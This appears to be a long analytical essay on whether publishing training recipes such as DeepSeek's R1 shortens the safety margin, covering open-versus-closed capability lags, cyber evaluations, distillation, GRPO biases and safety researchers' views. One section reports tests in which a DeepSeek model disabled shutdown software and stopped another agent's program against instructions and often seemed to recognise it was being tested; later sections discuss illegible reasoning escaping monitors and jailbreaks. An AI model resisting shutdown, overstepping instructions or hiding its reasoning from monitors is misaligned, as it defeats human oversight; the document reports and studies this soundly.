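The time that publication would have saved DeepSeek is much harder to estimate. DeepSeek would still have had to write software, collect problems and run the training even if it had known OpenAI's method from the first day. The whole step from V3 to R1 takes about 12 days on the 512 chips that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, so secrecy delayed DeepSeek by at most 118 days. ByteDance, which had the R1 paper, took eight weeks to match DeepSeek's result on a smaller model. If DeepSeek would also have needed eight weeks with a paper from OpenAI, secrecy delayed it by 74 days. That figure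 is very rough, since the two companies were training different models for different purposes.

Both ends of the interval are also open to dispute. R1 scored close to the full version of o1, which OpenAI didn't release until December 2024, and counting from that release gives about six weeks. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model and finds that it didn't catch up. The interval should arguably start earlier, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version working about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, secrecy barely delayed one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

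### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Nobody measures the safety margin directly. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which is a different thing, and they do it whether or not a model came with a recipe. The clearest definition comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* For an open model released on date *D* with score *S*:

lag = *D* − *T*

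Here *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind closed models on a widely used general index.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The leading open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

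General indexes provide little information about dangerous abilities in particular. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated company networks. One of these networks takes 32 steps to break into fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

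Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together from the pattern of successes. It then identifies the closed model that GLM-5.2 resembles in ability and calculates the lag from the two release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent cyber figure, which is for GLM-5.3.

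| Published | Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General set of tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
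| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed by the following summer. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI had also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

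Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives AISI's shortest lag more exactly as 4.3 months, or 131 days, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2. The interval between o1-preview and R1 was 130 days. R1's recipe had been public for well over a year by then, yet Z.ai took about as long to match a closed leader as DeepSeek had taken without a recipe. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's methods were secret and the two cases use different tests. Still, the similar lags make it hard to argue that DeepSeek's paper caused the lag to shrink sharply.

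SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This estimate is less precise than the government figures because Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that benchmark on it.

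### Why the true margin may be longer

Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results look similar. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote itself, they scored 42 and 78. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

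Measuring from release dates causes another error in the same direction, because a closed company may use a model internally for months, or offer it only to chosen customers, before releasing it to the public. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz argues for a lag of four to seven months, but says he is counting from public release and ignoring Mythos-class models. An estimate of the safety margin has to include them, because the margin begins with guarded models like Mythos Preview.

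The end date of the lag can also be wrong, because a lab may announce a model before releasing its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay adds only two weeks to a lag of several months. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could take fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone who has the weights can do this without Z.ai's training recipe.

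A lag in months measures how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

### A shared method and a tenfold gap in computing power

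*Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to doubt that recipes help trailing companies much. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the former name of Z.ai) combined. A method that makes training more efficient narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer companies more.

Suppose a large laboratory has 100 units of computing power, a small one has 10, and a new method doubles what each unit achieves. The table shows each laboratory's computing power multiplied by what each unit achieves.

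| Who has the method | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Only the large one | 200 | 10 | 20 times |
| Only the small one | 100 | 20 | 5 times |
| Both | 200 | 20 | 10 times |

If the large laboratory invents the method and publishes it, the gap falls from 20 times to 10. If the small one invents and publishes it, the gap grows from 5 times to 10, so a company in DeepSeek's position gives up an advantage over richer rivals when it publishes something new. Some methods also work better at larger scale. If this one quadrupled the large laboratory's efficiency and only doubled the small one's, the gap after sharing would be 20 times.

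Epoch AI gives several reasons why copying helps followers less than one might expect. Even if a follower understood a method on the day of its release, a new training run might take three months, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time. The leaders also read the followers' papers. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still need to find out what works, despite what they learn from others.

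The argument is persuasive about which company leads, but it doesn't settle the safety question, because the danger depends on what a laboratory can do, not on how far it trails the leader. Suppose that training a model to break into hospital networks takes 20 units in the table. The small laboratory can do it only with the method, although it trails the leader by a factor of 10 either way. Sharing the method has then made the capability available to one more developer, and to everyone if that developer releases the model's weights.

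Epoch AI's own figures also include a follower that nearly matched a leading model with much less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computation. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods would have cut the requirement by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. Something else must account for the remaining factor of six or seven, unless the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is badly wrong. Published recipes may explain some of it, but there are many other possible explanations.

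### Other ways to catch up

Distillation is the most obvious competing explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. It alleged that MiniMax had collected at least 10 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert, the Olmo researcher, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would total 100 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

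Anthropic is accusing its competitors, so its claims need more evidence than its word. Epoch AI mentions a suggestion that Anthropic's models may themselves have trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and isn't sure what to make of such claims. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a similar accusation from June 2026, when researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. GPT-5.5 had then been public for less than eight weeks, which is a tight schedule but a possible one, since fine-tuning on a finished set of answers is quick. Mowshowitz treats distillation from Claude as a fact.

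Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation, or learning from a rival's model, can cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. It compares distillation with inventing methods and copying methods, and thinks only distillation clearly favours poorer companies, because a rich company has no stronger model to learn from. If Epoch AI is right, withholding recipes would leave the followers' best route open, while hiding chains of thought or limiting access to the strongest models would make that route harder to use.

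Even so, distillation and recipes are hard to separate. A company that later distilled Claude may have got the idea, and some confidence that it would work, from the R1 paper's results for distilled models.

Researchers also carry methods between companies when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that they move from the leaders to smaller companies, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, and in the other direction. Other groups can also rediscover methods themselves. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published the same day the team's version appeared. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make other laboratories spend money on it.

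The lag also changes when companies change their minds about releasing weights. After R1 came out, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as one reason. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. If it released those too, the measured lag might shrink at once without anyone having learned a new method. R1 may therefore have shortened the lag partly by making open weights look like good business, an effect unrelated to what its paper explains.

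### A steady lag in a faster field

Suppose closed models need another 12 points on some index before they can do something dangerous, and open-weight models trail them by four months. At 12 points a year, closed models get there in 12 months and open ones in 16. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, those times fall to six and ten months. The lag is still four months, but people who start preparing today have ten months instead of 16 before the capability is freely available. They also face twice as many new abilities in each four-month period.

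A steady lag between open and closed models is poor evidence that recipes are harmless, because if laboratories learn from one another's papers and all speed up, the lag stays the same while everyone reaches the dangerous level sooner. This is part of Bostrom's worry about openness, and comparing open and closed models cannot test it. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. Both are closed models, and there is no public evidence of how much their developers took from published methods.

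AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models, an idea close to what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Some defenders need much more time than others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Most hospitals lack the skilled engineers who made it possible for Hugging Face to use a new model during an attack, so a few months' warning may help them very little unless someone else does the preparing.

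### What would isolate the recipe's effect

To separate the effect of recipes from everything else, researchers would have to compare companies that had a recipe with similar companies that didn't. One way is to record, for a few dozen methods, when the inventor first used each method, when it published the method, if it ever did, and when each competitor got it working. If competitors took two months with published methods and six with secret ones, publication would appear to shorten the delay by four months. The estimate could easily be biased, because companies don't choose at random what to publish. They may publish methods they expect to leak anyway, which would make publication look more important than it is.

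An experiment could measure how much published detail speeds up replication. Several teams of similar skill would get the same base model, number of chips and training problems. One team would know only that reasoning models exist, another would get the first version of the R1 paper, and a third would get the fuller Nature version. The organisers would ban distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and count the weeks and chip-hours each team needed to reach a target score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this would be expensive but feasible. The main difficulty would be finding the first team, because most capable engineers already know how DeepSeek trained R1. A newer, unpublished method would work better, if a closed company were willing to share one under a confidentiality agreement.

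Company accounts could also help. If recipes save followers much work, followers should use a smaller share of their computing power for experiments after an important paper. Epoch AI has figures for MiniMax and Zhipu, but a test would need comparable figures from before and after R1. Companies would also have to log which other models' outputs they trained on. Closed developers would have to disclose when a dangerous capability first appeared in their internal tests. Otherwise, outsiders can only guess when the safety margin began.

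## What outside researchers learned from published recipes

Supporters of publication promised that outsiders would use recipes to check what AI companies build. Many people studied R1 after January 2025, but much of their work didn't depend on DeepSeek's account of its training. Researchers can question a model through a public interface without knowing how it was trained, and they can also look inside it if its weights are public and they have enough chips. Only research that needed the recipe, because it examined the training method or ran it again, should count in favour of publishing recipes.

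### Tests through a public interface

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 working as an agent, to see whether it would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when told explicitly to allow it. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory during a long task, despite an instruction not to interfere. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including blackmail scenarios.

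DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or private access. The group used the interface that DeepSeek offers to any developer, and could have run the same tests on a closed model. Its results are a good example of outside scrutiny, but the group did not need published weights or recipes to get them.

Fangcun's researchers wrote that the DeepSeek model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". Reinforcement learning on long tasks could plausibly produce such a drive, since it rewards finishing, but nobody can confirm that by prompting the model. The researchers also warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. A tester would like to know whether DeepSeek had trained it on similar scenarios, but even the company's V4 report gives little detail about training data.

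### Research on the weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that R1's release enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. One of their two examples is work by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers record a network's internal activity as it produces an answer, which requires a copy of the weights but no knowledge of how DeepSeek trained the model. FAR.AI didn't need the recipe either when it removed the refusals from a distilled version of R1.

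Some research needed no more than a public interface to the model. Huan Sun and her colleagues, for example, tested R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data, and found it one of the best models at balancing ability with cost.

Casper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the field needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. They set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, one of which illustrates how a missing recipe hinders research. A developer can try to make a model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its pretraining data. Two groups found that filtering significantly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological risk, while a third found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues explain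 that precise comparisons are difficult because the documents released with models often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so, and researchers can't get this information by downloading the models.

### What peer review changed

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American. DeepSeek added material on data and safety to the Nature version in response to the referees. "DeepSeek basically showed its hand," Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News.

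Outside researchers could have produced DeepSeek's safety results themselves. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 and V3 scored slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety benchmarks but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. FAR.AI had already found that weakness in February 2025 by sending R1 such prompts. The discovery therefore didn't depend on the recipe, though it was still useful to have DeepSeek admit the weakness in print.

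By contrast, no amount of testing could have revealed the new training details. Kambhampati warns that a high score on a fixed benchmark may reflect answers the model memorised from the internet. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lets readers look into this. DeepSeek took its post-training mathematics problems only from competitions before 2023, and removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or its solution. DeepSeek concedes that this filter would miss a paraphrased question. It also states that V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024.

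The 2024 AIME, the source of R1's best-known score, took place before that date, so the training text could have included paraphrased questions and answers from it. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad took place after the cutoff. R1 solved 78.8 per cent of the problems there and 79.8 per cent on AIME. If the model had mostly memorised AIME, its score on the later contest should have been far lower. Memorisation could still have raised its AIME score slightly, since V3 and OpenAI's o1-mini each scored four points higher on the Chinese contest than on AIME, while R1 scored a point lower. The comparison is rough, but without the cutoff date a reader wouldn't know which contest was the fairer test.

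The review led to much less disclosure about the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* complains that the main text covers the data in one sentence and that the 83-page supplement doesn't explain where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raises copyright problems. This is slightly overstated, because the supplement names two programming-contest sites. The same critic calls the safety evaluation thorough but static, meaning it doesn't include attackers who adapt.

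DeepSeek's statements on data are also hard to reconcile. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from a research centre that grades companies on disclosure, quotes DeepSeek as saying it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. The supplement states that V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books. Both may be true if the licensed material consists of e-books or went into other models, but nobody outside the company can tell.

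### Biases in the GRPO formula

Outside researchers made more progress with the algorithm than with the data. In GRPO, an attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it depends on how many of the other attempts succeed. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each incorrect one. If one is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33, so the correct attempt's advantage is 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. If four are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.

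| Correct attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Some of this difference is reasonable, since a rare success carries more information than a common one. Subtracting the mean already accounts for that, giving the lone correct attempt 0.875 and each of the four correct attempts 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation then triples the 0.875 but only doubles the 0.5. The standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) calls a difficulty bias. In the last row of the table, the model has almost mastered the question, yet its one mistake is scaled up as much as a rare success on a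 hard question.

They found a second bias, related to length. GRPO as DeepSeek first published it in 2024 also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.0001 per token if it is 10,000 tokens long. Among correct answers, shorter ones get more reward per token. A model trained this way should gradually write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

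One of the most discussed results in the R1 paper was that R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek reported that the model used more tokens on complex problems than on easy ones, as though it had learned when to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argued that the training formula might account for some of the growth. They could spot the problem by reading the formula, without any chips or the model's weights. Nobody could have found it from R1's answers alone, because an answer's length doesn't show what caused it.

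It is less clear whether the bias affected R1 itself. The GRPO formula in the Nature supplement doesn't divide by length. DeepSeek may have dropped the division, or the supplement may give a simplified formula, and outsiders can't tell which without the unpublished training code. The supplement also suggests another cause for the longer answers. The older algorithm PPO penalizes the model at every token for moving away from a reference model, and DeepSeek notes that the accumulated penalty may stop answers from growing. GRPO handles the penalty differently, so R1-Zero's answers may have lengthened partly because this penalty didn't limit them in the same way.

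Liu and colleagues found the length bias in published code as well. Many open-source versions of PPO divide by response length, including those used in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two attempts to imitate R1-Zero. Their programmers apparently didn't intend this. Someone with only those projects' written descriptions would have missed it, which is a good argument for releasing code along with a recipe.

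### Why the answers get longer

Other researchers then derived the length bias separately and tested it in a training experiment (*RL in Name Only?*, 2025). They compared models trained only on correct responses with models trained on both correct and incorrect ones. The models trained on both wrote longer outputs, as expected if incorrect responses drive the growth.

*R²PO* (2026) measured answer lengths directly on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. After 100 steps of GRPO training, the average wrong answer had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. The growth in wrong answers fits the prediction, but correct answers should have become shorter and didn't. The increase is only 5 per cent, and it could have another cause, since the problems a model still gets wrong as it improves tend to be harder and may need longer answers anyway. The paper's modified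 method, also called R²PO, kept wrong answers at 282 tokens, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

The starting model matters too. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares a small Qwen base model with a small model distilled from R1. With GRPO's length weighting, training was unstable on the base model, whose attempts at the same problem varied greatly in length, and wrong answers were much longer than correct ones. Training was stable on the distilled model, which already wrote long chains of thought of more even length. A researcher who tested the weighting only on a distilled model could easily have concluded that it was harmless.

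ByteDance corrected GRPO's bias by giving every token the same weight, but this kind of correction can create a different bias. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies R1-Zero's kind of training to a trillion-parameter model, reports that weighting tokens equally gives long answers more credit overall. To find out whether the added length served a purpose, the researchers tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly at its first attempt, and found that its answers to these kept growing too. *Ring-Zero* calls this "length inertia" and presents it as proof that standard training makes a model lazy. The growth is strong evidence that length doesn't simply follow difficulty, but it doesn't show that equal token weighting is the cause.

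The same researchers found that under one answer format, responses quickly grew longer while the reward didn't improve. They switched to a stricter format that required the response to stop immediately after its final marker, which prevented the model from adding useless text at the end.

Safety researchers therefore have less reason to treat a long chain of thought as a sign of careful reasoning, since some of its length may come from how the training formula counts tokens. Longer chains also give human or automated monitors more to read.

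The bias doesn't invalidate every experiment done with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares what a model learns from correct attempts with what it learns from wrong ones, a comparison that a length bias could distort. The researchers repeated the work with Liu and colleagues' corrected formula and got the same trends.

These studies scrutinized a published method and found things the developer had not reported. But most of them aimed to improve training, which helps rival developers at least as much as auditors.

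### New abilities or better odds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model abilities that its base model lacked or only makes it use existing ones more reliably, a question with more direct consequences for safety.

They gave the models many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt:

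pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves some problem 2 per cent of the time. With 256 attempts, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 80 per cent, that rate has grown fortyfold, but the chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts has hardly changed. The trained model is much more useful, although the base model could already reach the answer. If training had added a new ability, the trained model would solve problems that the base model failed even with 256 attempts.

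Yue and colleagues conclude that models trained with current methods mostly remain limited to what their base models can do. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often improves a model's score on one attempt without widening the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrows that range.

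The reason, as Kambhampati points out about R1, is that a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, about 28 per cent of such groups contain at least one correct attempt. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 does. The model therefore learns almost nothing from problems just beyond its reach, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

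DeepSeek's own account is closer to this view than its reputation for "pure" reinforcement learning might suggest. DeepSeek states in the supplement that V3-Base had seen a great deal of reasoning text and could already produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened. On the hardest of five levels in a standard mathematics test, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55 per cent near the start of training to 90 per cent. This average doesn't show whether the model also began to solve problems it had always failed.

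Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that the models may explore poorly, or may never gain new experience because they don't act in an environment over several turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts their diagnosis of standard training but argues that a model can surpass its base model if it is trained on a curriculum, meaning problems arranged so that it can build up to harder ones. If that holds up for large models, the limit applies to R1's version of the recipe and may not apply to the next one.

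The finding is relevant to Mowshowitz's rule that anyone with a base model can cheaply make a reasoning model from it. If training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, a developer could estimate the risk before releasing the weights by sampling hundreds of answers to each dangerous task and checking whether any of them works. A success rate of one in 50 would be a serious warning, while failure on every attempt would be less worrying, at least until someone improves the recipe.

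The word "bounded" is not very reassuring, however. Someone attacking a hospital's network can't fail 49 times without risking detection, and a person who can't tell a working plan from a broken one gains nothing from a model that only occasionally writes a working one. For such people, a rise in the success rate from 2 to 80 per cent matters more than whether the ability is fundamentally new.

### The warning from mixed languages

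The best-known safety lesson from the R1 paper came from two findings. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and performance dropped slightly when DeepSeek made the model keep to one language. *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025), published in TIME, reported that this had alarmed some safety researchers.

Safety researchers worried more about the reward than about the model's use of Chinese. DeepSeek had rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers regardless of whether people could follow its reasoning. If models reason better when their reasoning doesn't have to be legible, developers will have a motive to drop that requirement, and models might eventually reason in ways that no safety team can read. Perrigo mentions that models might create their own nonhuman languages.

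The warning depends on the recipe. Anyone who ran R1-Zero's weights could have seen the model mix languages, but the weights don't show which reward produced the behaviour or how correcting it affected performance. Outsiders couldn't have drawn this lesson from o1, because OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained that model.

Details that DeepSeek published later seem to weaken the warning in one respect. DeepSeek trained one version of the seven-billion-parameter distilled model with the reward for keeping to one language and another without it. The two did about equally well in mathematics, and the reward reduced programming performance only slightly. DeepSeek also suspects that the language mixing arose because V3-Base's training text was mostly Chinese and English, which would make the mixing a result of the training data rather than a sign of a better way to reason.

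The experiment supports the worry in another respect, because without the language reward the model's language consistency got steadily worse over about 5,000 steps of training. Rewarding only correct answers did not keep the reasoning readable, even though the model had started from readable examples. The experiment also can't show how much a far more capable model might gain by abandoning human language, since the model it tested had only seven billion parameters.

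Early readers of the recipe could misjudge how much DeepSeek had shaped the chains of thought. Mowshowitz wrote that the company left the thinking "fully unconstrained" apart from the language check. This fairly describes the main reasoning stage but leaves out the safety reward in R1's last round.

Kambhampati raises a deeper objection, which applies even when the chain of thought is in legible English. Training rewards every token of an attempt that ends in a correct answer, including dead ends and digressions. He thinks it strange to train a model only on outcomes and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". If he is right, developers may never have had the written record of how the model reached its answer that Perrigo's sources fear losing. Kambhampati probably overstates the practical problem, since a chain of thought can reveal a harmful plan without describing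 every computation behind it. But his argument explains why a monitor shouldn't treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof that the model's reasoning was harmless.

The recipe also helps readers judge R1-Zero's apparent signs of reflection. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning a form of reflection at a particular stage. But DeepSeek had also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the rise. Readers can consider this explanation only because DeepSeek published both the word counts and the settings.

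Outsiders could investigate it by retraining a small model with a fixed length limit. They could test the language warning by training two copies of a model, applying the language reward to only one, and measuring how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in each. Published work on R1's method has focused much more on accuracy, stability and length. *R²PO* includes one small experiment related to reward hacking, with a deliberately misspecified reward. The model trained with GRPO had a format-error rate of 0.875 per cent, and the one trained with the paper's modified method had none. Formatting mistakes at that rate are poor evidence about what a model would do if cheating earned it a large reward.

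## How safety researchers' positions moved after R1

In 2023 and 2024, safety researchers argued mainly about whether developers should let people download model weights. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, defined open-sourcing as making a model's architecture and weights freely available. They thought this had usually done more good than harm, but expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to release that way, at least at first. Kapoor and colleagues replied to such warnings in early 2024 by asking what open models added to existing risks. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, asked companies to show auditors, though not necessarily the public, how they had trained their models, including the methods, code and data.

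*Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the standard approach before R1 as alignment plus access control. A few regulated companies would build the most advanced systems, give them goals that agree with human values, and stop others from modifying, stealing or abusing them. The essay argues that releases such as R1 undermine this approach because anyone can download and change the model. That argument is about the weights, but R1's recipe also undermined the assumption that only a few companies would know how to build such systems.

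The evidence for how views moved after R1 is a set of statements by individuals and organisations. It can't show what most safety researchers think, since those who write policy essays may think differently from those who don't. None of the people discussed below said that R1 had changed their mind about publishing recipes, though several changed their emphasis. The clearest stated change came from DeepSeek and concerned weights.

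### The first reactions, January 2025

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote after R1's release that China seemed to have nearly caught up with America. He added, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, "Any AI strategy that depends on a lasting U.S. lead is fragile." Hendrycks was discussing national strategy and did not say whether DeepSeek should have published its method.

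Soon afterwards Hendrycks wrote a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. They also proposed that rival states deter one another, which doesn't require America to stay ahead permanently. This was at most a change of emphasis, since Hendrycks still wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading.

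Mowshowitz rated R1 below o1, so he didn't accept that China had caught up. He agreed that a plan was fragile if it relied on a lasting American lead, or on closed models staying ahead of open ones. But he wrote that his short-term plan "does not change all that much", and warned readers that this should make them suspicious.

He gave several reasons. R1 made the problem more urgent, but he thought the basic facts were already accounted for. He favoured modest policies that a government might adopt, starting with gathering information about the largest companies and their training runs, and a government would need that information with or without R1. He saw the release as an argument for doing more, but didn't expect the Trump administration to do more. He still wanted cooperation with China and still thought it unlikely.

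His plan did not change after R1, though some of his beliefs did. He added to his argument the rule that anyone with a base model can cheaply make a reasoning model from it, but wrote that the main update had been V3, the base model, and that R1 was less surprising after it. He found it unclear whether R1 itself made human extinction more or less likely, but thought that continuing to release ever more capable models made it more likely. He asked researchers to look for ways to solve alignment that allow as much openness as possible.

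Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls at the end of the month. He too considered V3 the more important technical advance, and thought turning it into R1 had probably been very cheap. Several companies could make good reasoning models for the moment, but he expected this to end quickly as developers spent more on the new kind of training. If he was right, a published recipe would help followers only briefly, because the next model would need far more chips than the last. He therefore wanted stronger controls on selling chips to China, but days earlier Clark, another Anthropic founder, had concluded from R1 that controlling chips would not be enough.

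Amodei's forecast was about half right. The richest American companies kept a large advantage in computing power, but in 2026 several Chinese developers were still releasing reasoning models that trailed the leaders by only a few months.

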